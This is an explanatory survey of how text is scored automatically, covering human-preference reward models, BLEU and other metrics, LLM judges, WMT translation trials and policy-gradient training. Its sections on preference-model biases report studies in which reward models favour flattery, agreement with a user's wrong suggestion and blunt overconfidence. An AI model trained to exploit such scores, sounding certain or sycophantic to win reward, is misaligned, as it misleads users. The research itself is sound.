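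The labellers came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and were paid by the hour. They practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the real task. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because this exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

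The researchers checked labellers' work throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so labellers could be compared with each other, and the researchers sometimes did the task too. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed among themselves. Taking the majority of three labels increased agreement with the researchers, but Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to spend the money on labelling more pairs once each. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the preference model less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least didn't help.

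The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy in predicting choices the model had not seen, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model's size would take roughly three times as many comparisons. The existing comparisons had already taken thousands of hours to label. Huang and colleagues also found that larger preference models were more accurate.

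### How a preference model differs from BLEURT

The two differ in what they learn from and what they see:

| | BLEURT | Preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human data | ratings of single texts | choices between two texts |
| Loss | squared error | Bradley-Terry |
| Input | reference and candidate | prompt and candidate |
| Range of tasks | mainly translation | one in the 2020 study, many for chat assistants |
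| Texts in training | older systems' translations, altered Wikipedia sentences | often samples from the model to be optimised or its predecessors |

Like CometKiwi, a preference model scores a text without a reference. It can therefore give a high score to a good answer that no reference writer thought of. But it has no correct answer to compare the text with, so it can detect a false answer to a factual question only through what it learned in training.

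Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, sees the range of tasks as the key difference between reward models and metrics. Metrics usually measure particular qualities under definitions that different organisations can share, whereas a reward model may have to score jokes, computer code and refusals of dangerous requests on one scale. Proper refusals depend on the developer's policies, so two companies' reward models can score the same refusal differently without either being defective. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed general instructions, used comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

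The origin of the training texts matters most when a score is used to optimise a system. Sellam and colleagues made their synthetic sentences as varied as possible because, they explained, they could not have access to the systems that BLEURT would later score. Stiennon and colleagues could collect judgements on the kind of text they intended to optimise. They trained their first preference model on about 10,800 comparisons, all between summaries by people and by one early language model. They then used it to train a summarisation model or to select new summaries, sent some of the results to the labellers, and trained the next preference model on all the labels collected so far.

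By the end, the data included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from a policy (the text-generating model being trained) already optimised against an earlier preference model. The last preference model had therefore learned from some of the faults that optimisation produces, though not from those of the final policy, which did not exist yet. This differs from BLEURT only in practice, since a developer could collect new ratings and retrain BLEURT in the same way. Gehrmann notes that researchers later tested BLEURT as a reward model.

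### What the models learn besides quality

The loss falls when the network uses any feature that predicts people's choices, even if that feature isn't the reason for them. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and many asked for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where a request for advice is out of place. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, probably because such questions had been a sign of a good summary for other posts.

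The model with 6.7 billion parameters made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but it did worse on another test. Given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it favoured the single title in 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model. But when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the larger model favoured the original 97% of the time. Word-matching metrics would give the two versions nearly the same score.

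#### Length

The best-known bias is towards longer texts. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people and the preference models compare the versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, the larger model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time and people preferred it 76.4% of the time (an appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%). When the edit made the summary longer, both preferred the improved version about 89% of the time.

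The human choices show only a slight bias of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that the typical chosen summary in this dataset was 32 tokens long, compared with 30 for the typical rejected one. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. A network trained only on the choices has no direct way to separate the effect of added coverage from the effect of added length.

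Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards long answers, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, a short one averaging about 170 words and a long one averaging about 480. An unbiased model should rank the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the long correct answer far more than the short one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, did the reverse and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

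#### Formatting and vagueness

A modest tendency in the data, such as people choosing answers with lists more often, can become part of a preference model's score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many preference models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with no other information about the answers would score the structured one 0.64 higher, because that difference in scores predicts a 65.5% preference. The choices alone don't show whether people like lists or whether better answers happen to contain them.

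Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether preference models favour certain surface features more than people do. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The four preference models tested chose against the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. For lists, they differed from people only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too. A model's preference for a surface feature is therefore a fault only where it is stronger than readers' own. The samples are small, and a rewritten answer may differ in more than the intended feature, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

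*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a test that does not require rewriting answers. It gathers real conversations in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A model that relies on length and layout will get these pairs wrong.

#### Flattery and confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested whether preference models reward agreement with the user, known as sycophancy. To rule out errors caused by a model's inability to identify the correct answer, they kept only questions for which the model scored that answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user, and the five models favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

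All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated bluntly than when they were prefaced with an admission of doubt. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain when it is not. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from the network's internal vectors, but this did not work for sycophancy. Changes that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

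Correcting one bias can strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, its answers became shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

### LLM judges and written criteria

An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade a text or choose between two. The prompt contains the task, the text or texts and some instructions. The judge writes its verdict in words, often with reasons, so it needs no special output. It also needs no comparison data of its own, so a developer who wants to penalise padding can add a sentence to the prompt instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

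Many developers now give the judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria to check. For the leaflet, the criteria might be whether the translation forbids taking the drug, whether it says that this applies before the operation, and whether a patient could understand it. Candidate A would fail only the first criterion, and B would pass all three. If the first criterion carries half the weight and the others a quarter each, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. Unlike a preference model's score, a rubric score can be broken down by criterion. Gehrmann reports that Google used prompted scoring with rubrics alongside learned reward models to train Gemini 2.5.

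A rubric helps only if its criteria are clear and the judge applies them. Gehrmann notes that definitions of even a familiar term such as "hallucination rate" vary widely. He also cites two studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to judges' performance, which suggests that judges rely heavily on ideas of quality acquired in training. Judges can favour long or confident answers, put style before content, and change their choice when the two answers swap places. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three commercial models used as judges, all from 2024 or 2025, chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The preference models, which were trained directly on human choices, chose it at a rate closer to people's.

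## How well the scores agree with people

For several years, studies of translation found that metrics trained on human ratings agreed with people better than metrics that count matching words. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". The next two yearly trials supported this finding. Trained metrics did well even on translations by large language models, though the 2024 trial covered only three language pairs. In 2025, WMT tested far more languages and longer passages, and BLEU and chrF overtook the trained metrics.

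### The 2025 translation trial

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems for each pair. The source texts came from news, short stories, social media and transcribed speech, and the organisers used a program to choose passages that are hard to translate. Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs. Twelve of the scorers were general language models, which the organisers used as judges with the same prompt template and no reference.

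The table shows some of the results for the 14 language pairs with references. The system column gives soft pairwise accuracy and the segment column gives accuracy with tie calibration, both averaged over those pairs.

| Scorer | Type | Systems | Segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
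| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | matches word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | matches characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | matches word vectors | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | matches words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | control, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | learned metric without reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
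| Sentinel-src | control, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight. TASER-Ref prompts o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and GEMBA-v2 prompts a small version of GPT-4.1.

The table does not show how well people agree with each other, because the second set of human scores arrived too late for a complete analysis. The figures therefore measure agreement with one set of annotations, and the highest agreement a metric could be expected to reach is unknown, though below 1.

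The accuracy expected from chance is easier to estimate. Sentinel-src uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. At the segment level, it can be right only when the human scores tie, so its accuracy of 0.193 implies that they tied in about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered every pair at random, without ties, would get half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. YiSi-1, the best metric at this level, is only 0.16 above that and 0.019 above COMET-22.

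#### Systems and single passages

LLM judges were best at ranking systems. GPT-4.1 shared first place with TASER-Ref, although it had only the organisers' standard prompt and no reference. Results depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same prompt, the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.527, barely better than Sentinel-src, which cannot distinguish between systems.

The order was quite different for single passages. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore filled the first three ranks, and BLEU came sixth, ahead of COMET-22 and MetricX-25. Scorers whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. Claude 4's scores ordered passages worse than random ordering, although they ranked systems very well.

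Ties probably explain much of this contrast. Suppose an annotator gives two translations 78 and 84, and a judge gives both 85. The pair counts as wrong, and tie calibration can't help, because it can turn different scores into ties but can't separate equal ones. A judge that uses a few round numbers will get many pairs wrong this way, though its averages over a whole test set can still show which system is better. Lavie and colleagues call the segment results surprising and ask for further analysis.

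On English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had no references, prompted language models agreed best with people at both the system and segment levels. GEMBA-v2 reached 0.764 for systems and 0.512 for segments. CometKiwi is designed to work without references, but it reached only 0.517 and 0.485, lower than Sentinel-cand, a control that does not use the source text. Two language pairs are too few for a firm ranking, but a quality estimation metric that does worse than such a control is failing at its purpose.

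#### Why the older metrics did well

Lavie and colleagues first checked whether the result came from using soft pairwise accuracy, which averages the scores of single passages. BLEU does not compute a system's score that way. Plain pairwise accuracy avoids this problem and gave nearly the same values, 0.767 for BLEU and 0.701 for COMET-22.

COMET-22 did poorly partly because some translation systems were tuned on metrics, but it only matched BLEU even when those systems were left out. Something else must have removed the lead that trained metrics had in earlier years.

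The organisers suspect that the test material is the cause. The passages were longer and harder than before, there were fewer of them per language pair, and both the languages and the quality of the translations varied more. COMET-22 was trained on ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019 and on one other collection. Trained metrics tend to do worse on kinds of text that their training data lacked, a problem that a metric that counts characters avoids because it isn't trained. Trained metrics are also likely to score translations into less common languages too low.

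The choice of passages for human evaluation may also have helped the metrics agree with people. To save annotators' time, the organisers kept only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Metrics that compare strings can distinguish translations more easily when the strings differ more, but whether this raised their agreement is unknown.

The older metrics also depend heavily on good references. Annotators scored the references along with the systems' translations, without treating them as correct. In five language pairs the reference ranked first outright, but in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German it ranked near the middle. From the first group to the second, BLEU's system-level agreement fell by 0.151, chrF's by 0.152 and YiSi-1's by 0.163, while COMET-22's fell by only 0.043 and GPT-4.1's by 0.030. Agreement rose by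 between 0.11 and 0.20 for ten scorers that use no reference. The two groups differ in more than their references, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits how the metrics work, because similarity to the reference no longer identifies the best system when several systems translate better than the person who wrote the reference.

#### Disastrous translations

Good average agreement can hide failures on the worst texts. Some systems in the trial had produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could identify catastrophic translations, meaning those that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For each scorer they chose the threshold that worked best on these data. The results are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged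 translations that really were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic ones that the scorer flagged:

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

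The human ceiling here is well above every automatic scorer. All of the scorers appear to do well on Arabic, but Sentinel-src gets 76% there without seeing any translation. If about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, flagging every translation would give that value. BLEU's 18% for Serbian is puzzling, because a translation in Latin letters should share almost no words with a Cyrillic reference.

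The second annotator also did not do well in three other language pairs. Their F1 was 13% for English–Russian and 46% for English–Icelandic, the latter slightly below Claude 4's 49%. A scorer can't be expected to find the translations that one person considers disasters when a second person rarely agrees.

Other teams supplied test sets of deliberately difficult examples, which exposed further weaknesses, including gender bias and high scores for fluent text unrelated to the source.

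#### How large a difference has to be

A metric that usually ranks systems correctly can still be unreliable when two systems score almost the same. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the human scores differed significantly for every pair of systems, then fitted a curve to estimate the probability of a significant difference from the size of the metric difference. On BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, a lead of 3.0 points gave 80% confidence that annotators would find a significant difference. The same confidence required a lead of 2.8 points for chrF and 0.017 for COMET-22, whose scale runs roughly from 0 to 1.

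A much smaller lead can pass a statistical test on the metric's own scores: for BLEU, a lead of 0.87 points corresponded to 80% confidence of a significant result. A developer whose system gains 1 BLEU point may therefore have a real gain in BLEU but only weak evidence that readers would see an improvement. The thresholds pool 14 language pairs, and the organisers warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

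### The 2026 translation trial

WMT (2026) changed several things at once in the next trial. It covered 21 language pairs, with eight as priorities for participants who could not run them all, and its human scores came from contrastive ESA. Machine translations that people had corrected, or that a program had selected and reviewed, replaced the references that professionals had written from scratch.

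*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces some of the organisers' results for the eight priority pairs. These results again use soft pairwise accuracy for system-level agreement, but use a new measure, pairwise difference Pearson, for segment-level agreement. It finds the difference in human score and the difference in metric score between two translations, then correlates these differences over many such pairs.

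| Scorer | Type | Systems | Segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | matches characters | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | matches word vectors | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned metric | 0.822 | 0.540 |
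| CometKiwi | learned metric without reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The LLM judges now lead at both levels, and by a wide margin for single passages. They are newer models than those of 2025, which probably accounts for some of the change. The new measure should also help them, because it gives more weight to large differences in quality than to small ones, and it penalises an unwanted tie less than a measure that marks every pair right or wrong. The two years' figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show how much the judges themselves improved.

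Two results from 2025 held after the changes. chrF, which has no trained parts, again ranked systems better than COMET-22, although COMET-22 was slightly ahead on single passages. CometKiwi was again far behind. BERTScore dropped from just behind chrF on single passages to well below it. The corrected references add a new uncertainty for every metric that uses a reference. A reference that began as one system's output tends to keep that system's wording, so string matching may favour that system.

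Large commercial models top this table, but strong results did not require them. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

The Hunyuan Team also later added its own judge, TransRubric, to the comparison. TransRubric prompts Gemini 3.6 Flash to check a translation against written criteria, mark the type and severity of each problem, and then give a score. Its agreement with people was 0.920 for systems and 0.744 for segments, an average of 0.832. The official entry that used the same model averaged 0.830, so the detailed rubric made almost no difference to agreement, though it may help explain a score.

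#### A human comparison

*Hy-MT3* also provides a human ceiling for Chinese and English, which the main tables lack. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations, three for each of 217 source texts, from 0 to 100. Translation experts then revised these scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. For every pair of translations of the same source, the team checked whether an annotator preferred the one with the higher standard score.

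The average annotator was right for 54.7% of the pairs and the best for 61.3%. TransRubric, with two other language models as judges, was right for 59.9%, ranking fourth among the eleven. The annotators had an advantage because the standard was built on their own scores. The test comes from TransRubric's developers and covers only one pair of languages, but it suggests that an accuracy between 50% and 60% can be close to a professional's when the translations are similar in quality.

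The Hunyuan Team also presents its judge as more consistent than people. Scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs of the judge and 15.6 across ten annotators. This is unfair to the annotators because the comparison is between repeated runs of one judge and different people, and a judge that made the same mistake every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

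#### METEOR and BLEURT

WMT included neither METEOR nor BLEURT among its 48 scorers in 2025. Its planned baselines for 2026 were BERTScore, BLEU, spBLEU, chrF, COMET-22, YiSi-1 and four language models, again without either metric. There are therefore no figures for how well METEOR or BLEURT agrees with people on paragraph-length translations by current systems.

The results of related metrics are only indirect evidence. Like BLEURT, COMET-22 learned from ratings of older translations, so BLEURT could well have the same trouble with long passages and unfamiliar languages. METEOR would lack its full resources for most of the languages in these trials.

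### Instruction following

Chat assistants answer such varied requests that reference-based metrics look unsuitable for them, but BLEU did surprisingly well here all the same.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, sampled 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users judge two models' answers to the same request. The data contain no reference answers, so the researchers had nine language models write them. They dropped the requests that any of these models refused, which left 889. For each remaining request, they checked whether a scorer gave the higher score to the answer the user had preferred, which random guessing would do half the time.

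| Scorer | Agreement with users |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Preference model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Preference model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest model, but the section that reports the experiment gives 77.6%. With 889 requests, sampling error alone can move each figure by nearly 3 points in either direction. The preference models are probably better than BLEU, but not by much. The difference between the two preference models is too small to show which is better, although they ranked fourth and eleventh on RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models.

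Chang and colleagues do not report how often people agree with each other on these data, which would serve as a ceiling for the scores. The nearest figure is the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study, but those labellers had trained for a different task. Chatbot Arena's users follow no instructions and may want different things from an answer.

#### What the references contribute

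BLEU's formula hasn't changed since 2002 and includes no information about what makes a response helpful. That information comes from the models that wrote the references. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, answered once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure of 6.1 billion. The better response scored 0.18 on BLEU and the other scored 0.10, partly because the better one also contained the two headings and the number 6.1. Counting shared word sequences was a crude check of both format and facts here.

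The result therefore depends on the source of the reference. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when it used a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. When the reference came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU agreed with users less often than a rule that always chose the longer answer. Using more references also helped, as it did for candidate B in the hospital leaflet.

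A strong model can still write unsuitable references. BLEU agreed less with people when it used references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, the difference in length between references and answers had a correlation of −0.78 with BLEU's agreement with people. Chang and colleagues suggest that in long texts the many unmatched word sequences outweigh the few informative matches.

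Users tend to prefer longer answers, so some of BLEU's agreement with them may come from its brevity penalty alone. But the n-gram matches must also contribute, because with five references, BLEU agreed with users 9 points more than the rule of choosing the longer answer did. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU needed both the penalty and the matches to agree well with users.

With one reference answer written by Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each agreed with users about as well as BLEU did. The result therefore holds for several measures of similarity to a strong model's answer, not just BLEU.

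#### Mathematics

Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 comparisons by subject and used Claude's answers as the references. BLEU came closest to the preference models for writing and computer code, but did poorly for mathematics and reasoning.

The likely reason is that a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference, while a wrong one can match it closely. If the reference is "the journey takes 45 minutes", then "the journey takes 54 minutes" matches every word but one, and "three quarters of an hour" matches none. Writing a mathematical expression in an equivalent form can also reduce the match, and the program that splits text into words for BLEU may handle equations badly. One wrong word usually decides which answer a reader prefers in a calculation, but seldom does in an essay of hundreds of words.

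Chang and colleagues went on to train models with BLEU as the reward, which asks more of a metric than agreement on existing answers.

### Summarisation, and texts of similar quality

A metric can become less useful as the texts it scores improve, as ROUGE did on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries and checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the one the labeller preferred. It did so about 57% of the time for summaries by their early models, which had learned only from human examples. For summaries by the model they had trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Their preference model still agreed with labellers on those summaries 62% of the time.

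Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that the true difference in quality between two texts varies from pair to pair with standard deviation s. An annotator perceives this difference plus a random error with standard deviation 1, and a scorer measures it with a random error of standard deviation e. If everything follows a normal distribution and the errors are independent, the annotator's and the scorer's differences have the correlation

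ρ = s² / √((s² + 1)(s² + e²)),

and the two pick the same text with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The table gives this probability for a scorer without error, for a second annotator who is as accurate as the first, and for a crude metric with three times the annotator's error:

| Typical difference in quality (s) | Perfect scorer (e = 0) | Second annotator (e = 1) | Crude metric (e = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
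| 2 | 85% | 80% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 56% | 52% |

Agreement falls in every column when the texts are closer in quality, because the scorers' errors stay as large while the differences in quality shrink. The crude metric drops from 57% to 52%. ROUGE's similar drop may have the same cause, if the later model's summaries were closer to one another in quality. The human ceiling also drops, so the preference model's 62% may have been nearer to that ceiling than it seems.

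The arithmetic may be only part of the explanation. ROUGE scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Among weak summaries, overlap separates those that cover the main points from those that miss them. Once nearly all summaries cover the main points, people choose on other grounds, and ROUGE does not score a summary higher for improving on the reference. BLEU and chrF had the same problem at WMT 2025 with references that ranked in the middle.

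A single agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the texts were. Chatbot Arena users compared answers from two different models, often of unequal strength, so the figures of around 75% probably come from easier pairs than the 62% for summaries. Developers who use a score to select outputs or train a model usually compare several texts from one model, so agreement is likely to be lower than in a test with answers from many models.

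### Preference models and metrics on each other's tests

Gehrmann argues that preference models and metrics serve the same purpose, and that the two groups of researchers who study them have too little contact. The groups use different terms for the same ideas and run into the same problems, such as scores that depend on superficial features.

Gehrmann tested preference models and metrics on the same two datasets: RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for preference models, and SEAHORSE, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The tests showed that a metric built for a specific task can outperform general reward models on that task. A reward model that does well on chat may therefore not be the best choice for scoring translations.

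Specialised training does not guarantee close agreement with people either. In the WMT trials, general language models with a plain prompt ranked the 2025 systems better than COMET-22 and MetricX, which were trained on thousands of translation ratings. A specialised metric has an advantage only when the texts resemble its training data, and a general model has been trained on a far wider range of text.

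Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a preference model's scores on a common scale and averaged them. With a single reference written by Claude, the average agreed with users more often than either score alone. Averaging helps most when two scorers make different mistakes, which is plausible here because only BLEU uses a reference.

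## Why the scores give no gradient for each token, and how models are trained on them anyway

A metric that agrees with people can rank texts, but training a model on it also requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's weights would raise or lower some quantity. Ordinary training has a gradient for every token, but a score on a finished text has none, whether it comes from BLEU or from a preference model. Researchers therefore either estimate a gradient from sampled texts or replace the score with something smoother.

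### Ordinary training

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of a reference text from the ones before it. Suppose that after "the patient should" in the leaflet's reference translation, it gives "not" a probability of 0.3, "take" 0.6 and all other tokens together 0.1. The next token in the reference is "not", so the loss for that token is −log 0.3, or 1.20.

To get these probabilities, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. That gives −0.7 for "not" and 0.6 for "take". Training moves each logit against its slope, so "not" becomes more likely and "take" less likely. Training has an exact slope like this for every token in the vocabulary at every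 position in the text.

The corrections teach the model to imitate one reference. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference's own token, so moving probability from a nonsensical word to an acceptable synonym doesn't reduce it. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) describe a second problem, which they call exposure bias. During training the model predicts each word from the reference's preceding words, but when it generates text it predicts from its own, and one early mistake can lead to contexts that never occurred in training. If the model is instead trained on its own words with the reference still as the target, the two can become misaligned. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

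### What blocks the gradient

Suppose the model writes its own translation and BLEU scores the result. The program always picks the most probable token, and the translation follows the reference except for the choice after "the patient should". While "take" is more probable than "not", the output is candidate A, which scores 0.67. Once "not" is more probable, the output matches the reference and scores 1. Raising the probability of "not" from 0.30 to 0.31 changes neither the text nor the score. The score jumps at the point where the two tokens are equally probable, and its slope is zero on both sides of that point. Drawing tokens at random doesn't solve this, because each draw still yields one whole token.

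BLEU and METEOR would have no useful gradient even without this step. They count matches, and a word either matches or it doesn't, so no small change to "medicine" brings it closer to "drug".

BERTScore, BLEURT and preference models, by contrast, look up a vector, the input embedding, for every token they read. The calculations that follow are smooth, except at the points where BERTScore's best match switches from one token to another. A program can therefore compute how BLEURT's score would change if the vector for "take" moved slightly in any direction. But the policy output probabilities, not that vector. The program used them to pick the token "take", and BLEURT then looked up its vector. Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021) point out in *BERTTune* that BERTScore is itself differentiable, meaning that it has a usable slope, but that picking or sampling words stops the gradient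 from reaching the translation model.

The scorer also often splits text into tokens differently. A word that is one token for the policy may be two for BLEURT, so the policy's probability for that word doesn't correspond to a single BLEURT vector. A preference model can avoid this mismatch because developers often build it from the same language model as the policy, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Back to Basics*, but the sampling step still separates the two models.

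Finally, a single score for a whole text does not show how much each token contributed to it. Candidate A's score of 0.67 covers all nine words together, though the translation goes wrong at one point. Working out each token's contribution is called the credit assignment problem. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement with a preference model, in which the last token receives the score and every earlier token receives 0.

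| | Smooth in the scorer's input vectors | Smooth in the policy's probabilities | Separate value for each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in ordinary training | no scorer | yes | yes |
| BLEU, METEOR | no | no | no |
| BERTScore, BLEURT, preference models | yes | no | no |

### The policy gradient

The average score over all the texts a model might write changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, even though the score of one text may jump. In the leaflet example, suppose the program draws tokens at random, and the model writes "not" with probability p and candidate A otherwise. The average BLEU score is then 0.67 + 0.33p, which has a slope of 0.33 everywhere.

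In general, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and r(y) the score of that text, which researchers call its reward. The average reward is

J = Σ p(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Only p(y) depends on the model's weights, so the gradient, written ∇, is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y).

Nobody can add up all possible texts, but this sum can become an average over samples. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), so ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), and

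∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y).

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(y) ∇log p(y) over texts y sampled from the model, where r(y) is the reward and p(y) is the probability the model gives the text. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiable and can come from BLEU, a preference model or a person's rating. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

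The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, each multiplied by the same reward. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is close to ordinary training, except that the sampled token replaces the correct one and the reward determines how strongly training favours that token.

#### A two-token example

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token. It writes "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average reward equals the probability of "yes", and its slope with respect to the logit of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

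The sampled estimate matches this value only on average. The slope of log p is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the model writes "yes" and −0.6 if it writes "no". Multiplying by the reward gives 0.4 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4² − 0.24² = 0.0384.

Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from the reward reduces this noise. With a baseline of 0.6, the average reward, "yes" is 0.4 better than expected and "no" is 0.6 worse. The estimates become 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and −0.6 × −0.6 = 0.36. Both are now positive, so the update raises the logit of "yes" whichever token the model wrote.

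| Baseline | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0384 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.0096 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient if the baseline does not depend on the sampled token. *ResT* (2025) gives a short proof. The baseline adds a term proportional to Σ p ∇log p, which equals Σ ∇p. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

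The average reward is a common baseline, but a different constant minimises the variance. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives it as an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each sample's ∇log p. In this example it is (0.6 × 0.16 × 1) / (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.4, which removes the noise entirely, but only because there are two possible outputs. With thousands of possible texts, some noise always remains.

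#### Noise from irrelevant tokens

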